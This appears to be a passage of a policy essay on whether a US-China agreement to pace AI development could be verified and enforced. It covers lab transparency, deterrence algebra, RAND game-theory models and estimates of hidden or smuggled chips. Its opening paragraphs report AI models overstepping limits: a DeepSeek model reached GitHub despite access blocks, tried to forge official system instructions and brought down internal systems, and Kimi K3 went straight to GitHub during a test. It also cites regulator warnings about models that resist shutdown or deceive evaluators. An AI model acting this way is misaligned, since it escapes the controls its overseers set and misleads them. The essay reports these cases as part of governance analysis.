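Chinese laboratories disclose a fair number of problems in their technical papers. DeepSeek reported that a model reached the code-sharing site GitHub despite blocks on its access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Moonshot said that its agents sometimes crashed its systems during early testing of Kimi K3. But no paper that Colville examined describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment or harming another company. Outside evaluators have produced no evidence of such incidents either, so there may have been none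 to report.

Other disclosures are patchy. Only five of China's ten leading developers published safety test results with any release over the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI cited in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). China's cyber regulator updated its safety framework in September and warned about models that resist shutdown, deceive evaluators or escape test environments. Outsiders can learn from this what officials worry about, but not whether a model in a Chinese laboratory has done any of these things.

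The end of the ZCode affair is closer to what an inspector might face. Only Z.ai held the key to the uploaded files, so users could not open them or confirm that the company had deleted them. Z.ai cited an assessment by a Chinese security firm and a think tank affiliated with the industry ministry, which found that the cloud platform no longer held the data. *China's Z.ai disables AI coding assistant features after security issue*, a Reuters report in the Indian Express, adds that another company withdrew its complaint and said it had "wrong evidence". Z.ai also published ZCode's source code, but *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* (Stan, 2026) reports that the record of earlier changes was missing, according to the researcher who found the fault. These events show how hard it is to clear or convict a company when it holds the evidence and a body tied to its government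 helps to assess it, though they do not show that Z.ai lied.

**Whistleblowers.** Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post on X had 172 million views when *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced it. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. By contrast, many Chinese laboratories have no whistleblower policy, according to Colville. However, Coxon was legally free to criticise private companies, whereas an American who revealed a classified training run would risk prison, and the government would have chosen its staff with the risk of leaks in mind.

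**Foreign researchers.** China is in one respect more open to foreign researchers than the United States. Its companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so anyone can test them, whereas most leading American models are closed. In August, for example, the American start-up Frontier Security tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in an environment that let it reach a short list of websites, and the model immediately went to GitHub. But researchers can test only what a company has released, and they know much less about Chinese institutions. In June 2025, four months after China launched its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that little had been publicly reported about it.

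The United States is plainly easier to see into through the other channels, but most of the evidence concerns companies and their products. A secret state project would have no customers and would rarely appear in technical papers, and in either country its staff would face prosecution for talking. The United States would probably still be more open, since officials did leak the chip request, but the difference would be smaller than the record of 2026 suggests.

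### Evidence that does not depend on openness

Sacks's comparison weakens his case, because the Soviet Union also had a closed government and the United States still checked some of its promises on nuclear weapons. If promises about AI are harder to check, the reason must be that AI is easier to hide than missiles, which has little to do with how closed the Chinese government is.

Some AI activity, such as a small team's work on algorithms, is easy to hide, but a large training run is harder to hide. The Dossier says that AI emits no gases for a satellite to detect, but a big data centre gives off detectable heat. Chinese censors also cannot control records of chip sales outside China. The argument from secrecy is therefore strongest against rules on research and weakest against rules on large numbers of imported chips. It will become stronger against chip rules as Chinese firms make more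 of the country's chips at home.

*Pacing the Frontier* says that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace the frontier deliberately, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*. Its signatories do not claim that the means of checking already exist, so they and Sacks largely agree about the present state of the tools. They disagree about whether anybody could build good enough ones.

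### What the United States could hide

The United States has more chips than China, so if each country hid the same share, the American project would be larger. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators would miss 1.5 per cent of existing chips. If the United States had 10 million H100-equivalents and China had 2 million (both invented totals), investigators would miss 150,000 American chips and 30,000 Chinese ones. At 40 per cent of top speed, the American chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 19 days and the Chinese ones in about 96 days. To match the American project, China would have to hide 7.5 per cent of its chips, five times the American share, which a closed government might manage.

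The United States also runs classified AI programmes and is expanding them. Constantin (2026) describes an AI cloud inside data centres accredited for secret intelligence work in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*. Konkel (2026) reports in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* that Amazon has launched a cloud for contractors' classified work and offered the intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits. These networks are physically separate from ordinary ones. Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic declined to discuss the work with the New York Times because it was classified.

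At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, half of the $9 billion request would buy about 145,000 chips, nearly as many as in the invented American project. The officials said that the agencies wanted the chips to run the latest models for intelligence work, and did not mention training new ones, but the same chips can do both. A Chinese official judging whether the United States was complying would know of these chips mainly because somebody had leaked the request, and could not see what the chips were running.

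### Suspicion in Beijing

Chinese officials fear that rules would restrain China and leave American companies free, the reverse of what Sacks fears. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, wrote before the September summit that serious talks could start only once the United States had shown that safety rules were "equally effective for its own model companies". Amodei's essay called for joint pacing but also for continued limits on chip sales to China. The Foreign Ministry responded by denouncing "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In July, Xi had criticised "overstretching the national security concept", a criticism that The Korea Times links to American blacklists and export controls.

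Statements like these are partly bargaining, and not all Chinese officials dismiss the risks or the talks. Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, warned in September that people could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's powerful models to attack China's critical infrastructure. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries "should go ahead and build up" a dialogue on AI. Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute under the Beijing municipal government, went further in Study Times, a newspaper for Communist Party officials, writing that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was guaranteed to be controllable. He also warned against covering up problems with "information silos".

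China's government would also have to accept the terms. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. On this view, an agreement that froze the current ranking would favour the United States even if both sides fully complied.

### Spies, defectors and the cost of being the only one to comply

Closed governments also lose secrets. Defectors helped to expose the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes, although only years after each had begun. Such delay is likely if fear deters informers. In the earlier example of a project with 500 staff, if fear cut each person's chance of informing to a tenth of its original value, the chance of at least one informer within a year would fall from 92 to 22 per cent. Over five years, it would be 71 per cent. A closed government would have good reason to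 expect eventual exposure, but it might finish a training run long before then.

Open countries are also easier to spy on. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* mentions stolen secrets and model weights among the ways Chinese laboratories keep up, along with published research and ideas that spread from San Francisco house parties. Such leaks would also help Beijing judge whether American companies were complying, and Washington would get no similar help in return.

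ChinaTalk also questions how much of its lead the United States would lose if it slowed down alone. The article estimates that Chinese laboratories are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the American lead. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have proved. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait longer to copy it, and the gap might barely change. Limits on American companies' computing power would shrink the lead more, but probably would not eliminate it, according to the article.

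This reply works better for a modest slowdown than for a halt. If American companies stopped frontier training for several years and a hidden Chinese project continued, even a 14-month lead would probably run out. The estimates describe Chinese companies that work in the open with too few chips, but a government that put its best researchers and most of its hidden chips into one project might move faster.

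## The case for making cheating worse than cooperation

An agreement can work despite some of the doubt that worries Sacks if the expected penalty for cheating exceeds the gain. A railway that checks one passenger in twenty can still discourage people from travelling without a ticket if the fine is more than about twenty times the fare. By the same reasoning, an AI agreement must leave a government that cheats unambiguously worse off than one that cooperates.

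Governments could all accept that sentence and still disagree about how large the penalty should be and how likely they must be to impose it. Simple algebra makes the condition more precise.

### How large a penalty has to be

Take the position of a government that keeps the agreement while the others do the same, and count it as zero. Four quantities then determine whether cheating pays:

- g is what a government gains, compared with cooperating, if it cheats successfully.
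- L is what a government loses, compared with cooperating, if the other parties punish it.
- p is the chance that they catch and punish a cheat in time.
- f is the chance that they wrongly punish a government that is complying.

A complying government expects to lose fL on average. A cheat has a chance of 1 − p of gaining g and a chance of p of losing L, so it expects (1 − p)g − pL. Compliance pays if

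−fL ≥ (1 − p)g − pL

which rearranges to

(p − f)L ≥ (1 − p)g

Suppose that a successful cheat gains 10, in arbitrary units. The table gives the smallest L that makes compliance pay.

| Chance of catching and punishing a cheat in time (p) | Smallest L if f is zero | Smallest L if f is 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 50 per cent | 10 | 11.1 |
| 20 per cent | 40 | 53.3 |
| 10 per cent | 90 | 180 |
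| 5 per cent | 190 | No penalty is large enough |

When inspectors are very likely to catch a cheat, a modest penalty is enough. If they have a 10 per cent chance, the penalty has to be nine times the gain from cheating, even if nobody ever punishes an honest government. In the bottom right-hand corner, an honest government is as likely to be punished as a cheat, so raising the penalty gives nobody a reason to comply.

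Making a punished cheat worse off than a cooperator is therefore necessary to deter cheating, but not sufficient. If L is 1, the punished cheat is worse off, but cheating is still worthwhile unless p is at least 91 per cent.

L is also a net figure. If a cheating government loses 15 to sanctions but keeps secretly discovered algorithms worth 5, L is only 10. Other governments can seize or destroy its chips, but its researchers would still know the algorithms.

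The chance p depends on the other governments as well as on the inspectors. If inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of finding a hidden project in time, and the other governments then have a 50 per cent chance of acting, p is 40 per cent and L must be at least 15. If the governments were certain to act, an L of 2.5 would be enough. Doubts about whether governments will carry out their threats can therefore matter as much as gaps in inspection.

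The required penalty also depends on how skilled the cheat is. In the earlier example with six layers of verification, a penalty of less than 0.1 would deter the clumsy governments, but deterring the skilled ones, which had only a 26 per cent chance of getting caught, would take a penalty of about 28. An agreement between major powers would need a penalty close to the larger figure.

### Why the cheat's own estimates matter

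The algebra uses one value for each quantity, but a government decides whether to cheat using its own estimates. Suppose negotiators set a penalty of 20 because they believe that a country would gain 10 by cheating successfully and that the chance of catching it in time is 50 per cent. They calculate that a country that cheats should expect to lose 5. One country's leaders, however, may think that success is worth 15 and that their security service can reduce the chance of punishment to 40 per cent. They would expect to gain 1 by cheating, and only a penalty of at least 22.5 would deter them.

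For cheating to be "unambiguously" worse than cooperation, it has to look like a loss even on the most optimistic estimate that a government might plausibly hold. If leaders think that the first country to build highly capable AI will dominate all the others, they may put the gain from cheating at 100 instead of 10, and the penalty has to grow in the same proportion.

The other parties can try to change these estimates by showing what their inspectors can do. Published tests like the ones Lucid Computing runs on monitoring devices would give a potential cheat some evidence about its chances. Intelligence agencies find this harder. An informant inside a ministry raises the true value of p but does not deter the ministry while it believes it has no informants, and revealing the informant would end the advantage.

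A government can also misjudge what counts as cheating. *Proving the Negative*, a 2026 article in the online defence and strategy magazine War on the Rocks, examines a hypothetical pact under which the United States and China would have to declare training runs above a set size and let each other monitor them. The two countries would also agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. Without these terms, a government might expect, perhaps correctly, to get away with a run slightly above the threshold by calling it an accounting error.

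The loss also has to matter to whoever makes the decision. Sanctions that make a population poorer may do little harm to a ruler who doesn't face elections and whose supporters still get what they need. For that ruler, L is smaller than the damage to the economy suggests.

### Penalties that keep honest governments out

If very large penalties had no drawbacks, negotiators could make up for poor inspection by threatening ruin. The drawback is that honest governments would also have to accept the threat, and inspectors make mistakes. A government that intends to comply should join only if

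V − fL > N

where V is the value to it of cooperation and N is the value of having no deal.

Suppose that cooperation is worth 3 more than no deal, and that f, the chance of wrongly penalising an honest government, is 5 per cent. Joining is then worthwhile for an honest government only if the penalty, L, is less than 60. If successful cheating brings a gain of 10 and the chance of catching a cheat in time is 50 per cent, any L between about 11 and 60 would deter cheating and still leave honest governments willing to join. If the chance of catching a cheat is 20 per cent, L would have to be between about 53 and 60. Below about 19 per cent, any penalty large enough to deter cheating would also deter honest governments from joining.

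Reducing mistakes therefore helps more than increasing the penalty. If f fell to 1 per cent, an honest government could accept an L of almost 300, and some workable penalty would exist as long as p was above about 4 per cent. Following up each alarm with a challenge inspection would reduce f, but a cheating government can continue its work in the meantime, so an investigation that is too careful also lowers p.

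V and N also vary from country to country, and this may be harder to fix. War on the Rocks argues that mutual warning of large training runs makes sense if neither side expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. A country that is ahead and expects its lead to be decisive would have no incentive to take part, because warning its rival would weaken that lead. For such a country, N is higher than V before any penalties are applied.

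Friedman finds a similar problem in Plan A, which would give China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and an eventual place near the frontier. He thinks these concessions are the most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington, but that Beijing would see an agreement preserving a decisive American advantage as containment. If he is right, each change that raises V for one country lowers it for the other. Negotiators could still succeed if both countries feared an uncontrolled race enough, since that fear lowers N for both.

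The agreement can also make cooperation more attractive by letting members keep some of the benefits of AI. Scher and colleagues would halt dangerous advances but preserve access to current, beneficial applications, so members would give up less than if they had to forgo AI entirely.

### What the penalty could be

A talk by Aaron Scher of MIRI, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, covers measures against violators that range from sanctions to the destruction of infrastructure. These measures differ in how fast they work, how easily governments can reverse them after a mistake, and how much they burden the governments that impose them.

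Governments can adjust sanctions to the seriousness of a breach and lift them if the accusation turns out to be false, which keeps fL low. But sanctions take effect slowly. The United States also has less leverage over China because it already withholds its most advanced chips. An agreement that relaxed export controls would give China something to lose, though China could also stockpile chips while the controls were relaxed.

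**Loss of chips.** Plan A includes a much harsher threat called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. As Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes it, the United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, and American chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China. China could stop the chips by withholding the messages, and its forces could reach the sites because Mongolia borders China. China's newest chips would be similarly exposed to the United States.

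A threat like this could take effect very quickly. Switching chips off is reversible, but destroying them is not, so destroying them after a false alarm would be an enormous loss for an honest country. The punisher would have to expect retaliation against its own chips. The threat would also reach only the chips in declared data centres, and a government might sacrifice those if it believed that its hidden project was about to succeed.

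Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains that Plan A needs such a severe threat because chips would accumulate during a long slowdown. If the deal then collapsed, this stockpile, which Forethought calls "dry tinder", could fuel a very rapid burst of AI progress. The g in the deterrence condition would therefore rise every year, so a penalty that was large enough at the start might later be too small.

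The stockpile also affects whether the deal is worth joining. If rapid AI progress would almost certainly kill everyone, speeding it up adds little danger. Forethought contrasts this with a case where the risk of extinction is 10 per cent and a shortage of computing power would otherwise prevent an explosion in AI capabilities. There, a deal that built up a stockpile and then collapsed could leave the world much worse off than no deal. A government that believes it is in the second case should lower its estimate of V to allow for a possible collapse.

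Members of an AI agreement could share safety research and access to models or computing facilities. If they expelled a government for cheating, it would lose these benefits. *Who's Driving?* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the development of AGI, argues that shared investments in safety become more valuable as more parties take part. If so, a government would lose more by being expelled from an agreement with more members.

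A government expelled by mistake goes back to having no deal, so it loses only V − N. Joining therefore always pays as long as V is higher than N and f is below 100 per cent. But the same limit on losses makes expulsion a weak deterrent. If cooperation is worth 3 more than no deal and successful cheating gains a further 10, the threat works only when p is at least 77 per cent, even with no wrongful expulsions. If shared benefits raised the value of cooperation to 10 more than no deal, 50 per cent would be enough. These figures slightly overstate how well expulsion deters cheating, because an expelled government would also be free to develop AI openly, and the other members might feel forced to resume the race.

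**Sabotage.** Sanctions and expulsion deter governments from cheating by threatening to punish them (deterrence by punishment). Sabotage can also deter them by making cheating unlikely to succeed (deterrence by denial). If other governments disable a hidden data centre early enough, the cheating government loses the chips and the advantage it hoped to get from them. However, the saboteurs need to know where the data centre is, and mistakenly attacking a hospital's servers or a military command system could start a larger conflict. Some strategists would make sabotage a standing policy even without an agreement.

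Any of these penalties could be automatic, and *Who's Driving?* includes "automated deterrence" among its proposed mechanisms. If a penalty took effect without a political decision, a government that cheated could not hope that the others would be too afraid to impose it, but an honest government would have less chance to explain a false alarm.

Penalties on individuals could also help deter cheating. *Article IX* on the If Anyone Builds It website, part of a draft treaty, would require each country to punish its own researchers and organisations for restricted research. The penalties would have to be "proportionate to the severity of the violation" and also a "sufficient deterrent". These aims can conflict. If a researcher has a 5 per cent chance of getting caught, the penalty needed to deter them may be far larger than the offence seems to deserve. Such laws could discourage a company or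 laboratory from cheating without its government's knowledge, but they would not deter a project run by the government itself, because its prosecutors would not charge the researchers.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

The deterrence condition takes the gain from cheating as given. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out where that gain comes from and when two countries would hold back without any penalty. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks that matter economically or militarily.

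In the basic model, two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that builds AGI first receives a reward A, and the other receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the country at the baseline pace has a lower chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added danger of misuse, war or loss of control over the AI.

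A country whose rival holds back can therefore improve its expected reward by accelerating, but it also brings the shared cost on itself. Accelerating pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30 per cent. These invented numbers show how the outcome changes with the shared cost. The left-hand side is 16, and the two countries' expected payoffs are as follows.

| Choices | If the shared cost is 10 | If the shared cost is 25 |
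|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 66 for that country, 34 for the other | 51 for that country, 19 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 35 each |

With a shared cost of 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would have had if both had held back. Promises alone would not help. But if accelerating always brought a penalty of more than 6, neither country would gain by accelerating while the other held back.

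With a shared cost of 25, the countries are in a coordination game. Because each fears disaster, neither wants to accelerate if the other is holding back. But if one accelerates, the other does better by accelerating too, since it will bear the shared cost either way. In this example, a government should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 64 per cent chance that its rival is doing so (16 divided by 25).

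Verification would therefore serve a different purpose in each game. When the fear of disaster is strong, inspectors need to reassure governments that the others are complying. When the reward for being first outweighs that fear, inspectors also need to catch cheats so that the other governments can punish them. Abraham and colleagues say that even when incentives favour cooperation, it requires reliable ways to share information and verify commitments.

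In the second model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and each earns something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. They can now use a strategy called a grim trigger, in which both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. A country that breaks the deal gets an advantage for one round and then loses the benefits of cooperation.

Whether a country gains by breaking the deal depends partly on how soon AGI is likely to arrive. This example keeps the first column of the table and treats each round as a year. Suppose each country earns 3 a year if both hold back and 2 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 5. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any year, holding back is worth about 15 more than breaking the deal. With a 50 per cent chance, it is worth only 1.5 more. With a 90 per cent chance, breaking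 the deal is worth almost 5 more, because the country will probably win or lose the race before its rival can respond.

A known end date is also a problem. Abraham and colleagues point out that if a prisoner's dilemma lasts for a fixed, known number of rounds, rational players accelerate in every round. Both accelerate in the last round because nobody can punish them afterward. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they accelerate then too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. Real governments may not reason this mechanically, but an agreement that expired on a fixed date, with nothing to replace it, would give them a reason to cheat near the end.

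The model assumes that both countries have the same payoffs and information, which Abraham and colleagues list among its limitations. They also mention that a country in second place might benefit from the leader's work. If Chinese companies can copy most of what American ones discover, the gap between A and B is smaller than leaders in Washington assume, and so is the temptation to accelerate. And if a catastrophe is more likely when both countries race than when only one does, a country also has some reason to hold back even when its rival does not.

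### Adding secrecy and domestic oversight

The grim trigger works only if each country can see what the other has done. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (Sytsma and Moon, 2026) models the conditions under which two rivals could sustain mutual restraint even though neither can directly observe whether the other is complying.

Their model has two stages. In the first, each state chooses how much oversight to impose on its AI industry, beyond what its domestic policy requires anyway. In the second, the two states interact repeatedly until AGI arrives, and in each period a state can comply, race openly or cheat in secret. The 2025 model offered only a baseline and an accelerated pace, so it had no separate option of pretending to comply.

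The first stage, domestic oversight, matters because of its effect on the second. Registers of computing power, licences, audits of data centres and incident reports produce evidence about what an industry is doing. Without that evidence, a state cannot prove to a rival that it is complying, and may not know whether it is. For example, an American president could honestly promise that no company would exceed a cap and then learn that one had. In the deterrence condition, domestic oversight raises p by making cheating easier to spot, and it can lower f by giving an honest government records it can use to answer an accusation.

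Records that a government collects and controls may not convince a rival, so domestic oversight helps restraint most if the rival can test those records.

Sytsma and Moon find that mutual doubt can leave both countries opaque even when both would prefer restraint. Suppose, as an invented example, that each country loses 1 by building oversight and gains 4 from mutual restraint, which is possible only if both build the oversight. A country should build it if it thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that its rival will too. If one rival would lose 3 instead of 1, perhaps because its leaders fear spies or public embarrassment, it needs to be more than 75 per cent confident. If it is only 60 per cent confident, it stays opaque, and the other country has no reason to build oversight that will achieve nothing.

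This is why Sytsma and Moon say that the rival who finds transparency more costly determines whether restraint is feasible. They suggest that states consider lowering a rival's costs through technical help or shared monitoring platforms. In the example, halving the higher cost would reduce the necessary confidence from 75 to 37.5 per cent. They also recommend verification methods that keep sensitive information private, which would lower the cost too. American critics of a deal with China might dislike paying for oversight of China, but it could cost less than the intelligence work needed to obtain the same evidence without China's help.

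### What fear of catastrophe can and cannot deter

A state that cheats may expect to suffer from any disaster it causes. Sytsma and Moon describe such a state as partly self-deterred. Suppose a successful secret project would bring an advantage of 10 but add a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would cost the state 300. The expected cost is 6, so the real gain is only 4. With a 50 per cent chance of catching the state and no wrongful punishment, the penalty needed to deter it falls from 10 to 4. If the added chance of catastrophe were 4 per cent, the expected cost would be 12 and the state would have no reason to cheat.

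A separate RAND model supports the general idea. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a model of the AI race to include cumulative risks from misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and the spread of the technology, and concludes that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

But fear of catastrophe doesn't deter every kind of cheating. Sytsma and Moon distinguish this fear from the desire to reach AGI first, and say that deterring a state driven only by that desire requires detection. A government might also believe that its own scientists are careful enough to avoid a disaster that less careful foreigners would cause. It would then support strict safety limits on its rivals while still considering its own secret project safe. Evidence that AI is dangerous in everyone's hands would reduce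 the temptation to cheat, but a country could become more tempted if it had evidence that its own safety methods work.

### Why punishment weakens as AGI approaches

Most penalties do their damage over time. Suppose that sanctions impose a loss of 5 a year on a government caught cheating, and stop mattering once AGI arrives because the winner can then ignore them. If cheating has an even chance of success and success is worth 10, the loss from being caught has to be at least 10 to deter it, which takes two years of sanctions. A government that expects AGI five years after it is caught would lose 25 and do better to comply, but one that expects AGI after a year would lose only 5 and do better to cheat.

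Sytsma and Moon reach the same conclusion from their model. Verification deters cheating less as rivals come to believe that AGI is near, because little time would remain to punish anyone. Rivals' beliefs matter more than the true date, so a wave of impressive results from AI companies could weaken an agreement even if AGI were still decades away. Inspectors would also have less time to find a hidden project, so p would fall along with L.

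The parties could prefer faster penalties, such as shutting down chips, and could prepare penalties before they need them. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, recommend preparing early in an interview with Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* (2026). They expect a rogue AI incident with a large death toll, after which Trump would deal directly with Xi rather than through a treaty, because the US Senate would have to ratify a treaty. They want the United States to have enforcement tools ready by then. If a deal did follow such a disaster, negotiators would have little time to invent new penalties and persuade each other that they worked.

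Sytsma and Moon think that just before AGI, the only instruments that may still deter cheating are those that tie what happens after AGI to how states behaved before it. They recommend developing these early, while the threat of ordinary punishment can still reinforce them. For instance, an agreement might promise every member a share of the income from AGI, whichever country built it, but exclude any member that had cheated.

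Such a promise would work well against a government that expected to lose the race, since cheating would forfeit its share of a rival's success. It would work less well against a government that expected its hidden project to win, because if it won, it would control the AGI and its income, and the others would have to find some way to take its share back.

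## How much computing power a government could hide

To run a hidden project, a government needs chips that inspectors don't know about. No government has yet had to hide AI chips from inspectors under an agreement, so the available numbers are forecasts or estimates of how many chips smugglers have moved past American export controls.

### What inspectors might miss

Plan A's supplement on covert projects gives the most precise forecast. In it, the AI Futures Project considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins one year before the deal. It estimates that, if both governments act competently, China could have hidden between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI-relevant computing power by the start of the deal (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The AI Futures Project calls its modelling a current best guess and says that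 members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects.

The "unambiguous evidence" standard makes the diverter's task easier. A diversion would count as a success even if American officials strongly suspected that chips were missing, as long as they could not prove it.

The number of chips these percentages represent depends on when the deal starts. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents were roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. Plan A's range would be about 22,000 to 310,000 H100-equivalents of that stock. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, so the same percentages would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. Starting the deal three years later would therefore let a cheating government hide about nine times as much computing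 power, even if inspectors were just as good at finding chips.

When the Plan A scenario came out, the median estimate of a secret project's computing power was 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is 0.75 per cent of the total stock of 200 million, near the middle of the range, but a member of the Plan A project says that the estimate does not yet take detection into account. China has 500,000 H100-equivalents in a branch of the story where it runs a covert project. That is 0.25 per cent of the stock, towards the lower end of the range. The same member thinks that other countries would very likely detect a project of this size, though he is less sure of it without new tools such as reliable lie detectors.

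The supplement's range is a share of the world's chips, and China owns only a small part of those. Astral Codex Ten puts the share that investigators could find at 98.5 per cent of existing chips, but then concludes that the United States could locate at least 98.5 per cent of China's. On Epoch AI's median figures, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Hiding 1.5 per cent of its own chips would give it 30,000, but hiding chips equal to 1.4 per cent of the world's total would give it about 310,000, or 15 per cent of everything it owned. Anyone who applies the 98.5 per cent to China alone could therefore underestimate a hidden Chinese project by a factor of ten.

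The argument that a government could hide only a small percentage of its computing power rests on where chips are now. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, so inspectors would know where to begin. The remaining 1 per cent would have been about 220,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. But owners chose where to put their chips when they had no reason to hide them. A government with a year's warning could move some chips out of the large sites, and the supplement tries to model this.

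MIRI's estimate is much less formal. Its post on covert projects says that nobody knows how many chips would escape monitoring under the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, and offers a guess of 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. This includes chips held by anyone, so a single government might control only some of them. The range is about 0.05 to 2.3 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025, which includes all of Plan A's range. The overlap is weak support for either estimate, because both assume cooperative governments and good access to supply-chain records.

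MIRI expects the stock of unmonitored chips to shrink as they wear out, although I know of no good estimate of how long that takes. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, a stock of 500,000 would fall to about 295,000 after five years. This helps inspectors only if they have also stopped new chips from being diverted from the factories.

### What smugglers have already moved

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about as much computing power as the American developer xAI had at the time, and about a third of China's total. If the true figure were at the top of the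 interval, most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled.

Epoch AI reached these numbers by estimating smuggling in two ways, from the chips that leave the legitimate supply chain and from the chips that are sold or passed on in China.

Epoch AI collected allegations of chip smuggling to China from indictments and press investigations. They cover about 157,000 chips, with the combined computing power of 282,000 Nvidia H100s. Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of that computing power. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting Nvidia chips worth $2.5 billion. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, appears to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI reduces the total, then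 raises it to account for undetected smuggling.

That scaling greatly affects the result. Suppose, to use a round number, that the known cases brought 150,000 H100-equivalents into China. The total smuggled would be about 190,000 if those cases were 80 per cent of all smuggling, 600,000 if they were 25 per cent, and 1.5 million if they were 10 per cent. Epoch AI uses 25 per cent as its central figure, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud have found detection rates of 25 and 33 per cent. It gives the range as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote, and acknowledges that the evidence can't settle what the true share is.

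Officials may also know more than the public record shows. The US Commerce Department put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to one customer long before the indictment made the case public.

For the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times had found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers for that year, most selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips each. It then raised the total to include chips that buyers import without a dealer.

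The estimate based on allegations has a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the one based on dealers has a median of about 700,000. These medians are close, which is somewhat reassuring, but the top of each estimate's interval is about ten times the bottom, so the two intervals were likely to overlap anyway.

Other estimates are similar, partly because they share a method. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk extended that work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI drew on the CNAS work for its own count of dealers. For more direct evidence, CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The server listings that gave a quantity offered about 1,200 chips on average, but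 dealers may exaggerate their stock or advertise the same chips as other dealers.

### Why a smuggled chip is not a hidden chip

The table compares the three estimates with the world's stock of chips at the end of 2025. Plan A's percentages come from its supplement, and its chip numbers are those percentages of that stock.

| Estimate | What it counts | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
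| AI Futures Project | Chips China could divert without leaving unambiguous evidence | About 22,000 to 310,000 | 0.1 to 1.4 per cent |
| MIRI | All chips that monitoring would miss | 10,000 to 500,000 | 0.05 to 2.3 per cent |
| Epoch AI | Chips that smugglers brought into China by the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 1.3 to 7.3 per cent |

The low end of Epoch AI's range is roughly the high end of Plan A's. Both forecasts look low compared with the smuggling record, but smuggling isn't a fair test of concealment because the smugglers had an easier task in several ways.

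Smuggled chips only have to be hidden until they reach China. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal there, so a buyer can openly put them in an ordinary data centre, connect it to the grid and hire staff. Under an agreement, possessing unregistered chips would itself be a violation, so a government would have to hide them while they ran, perhaps for the ten years that the deal lasts in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*.

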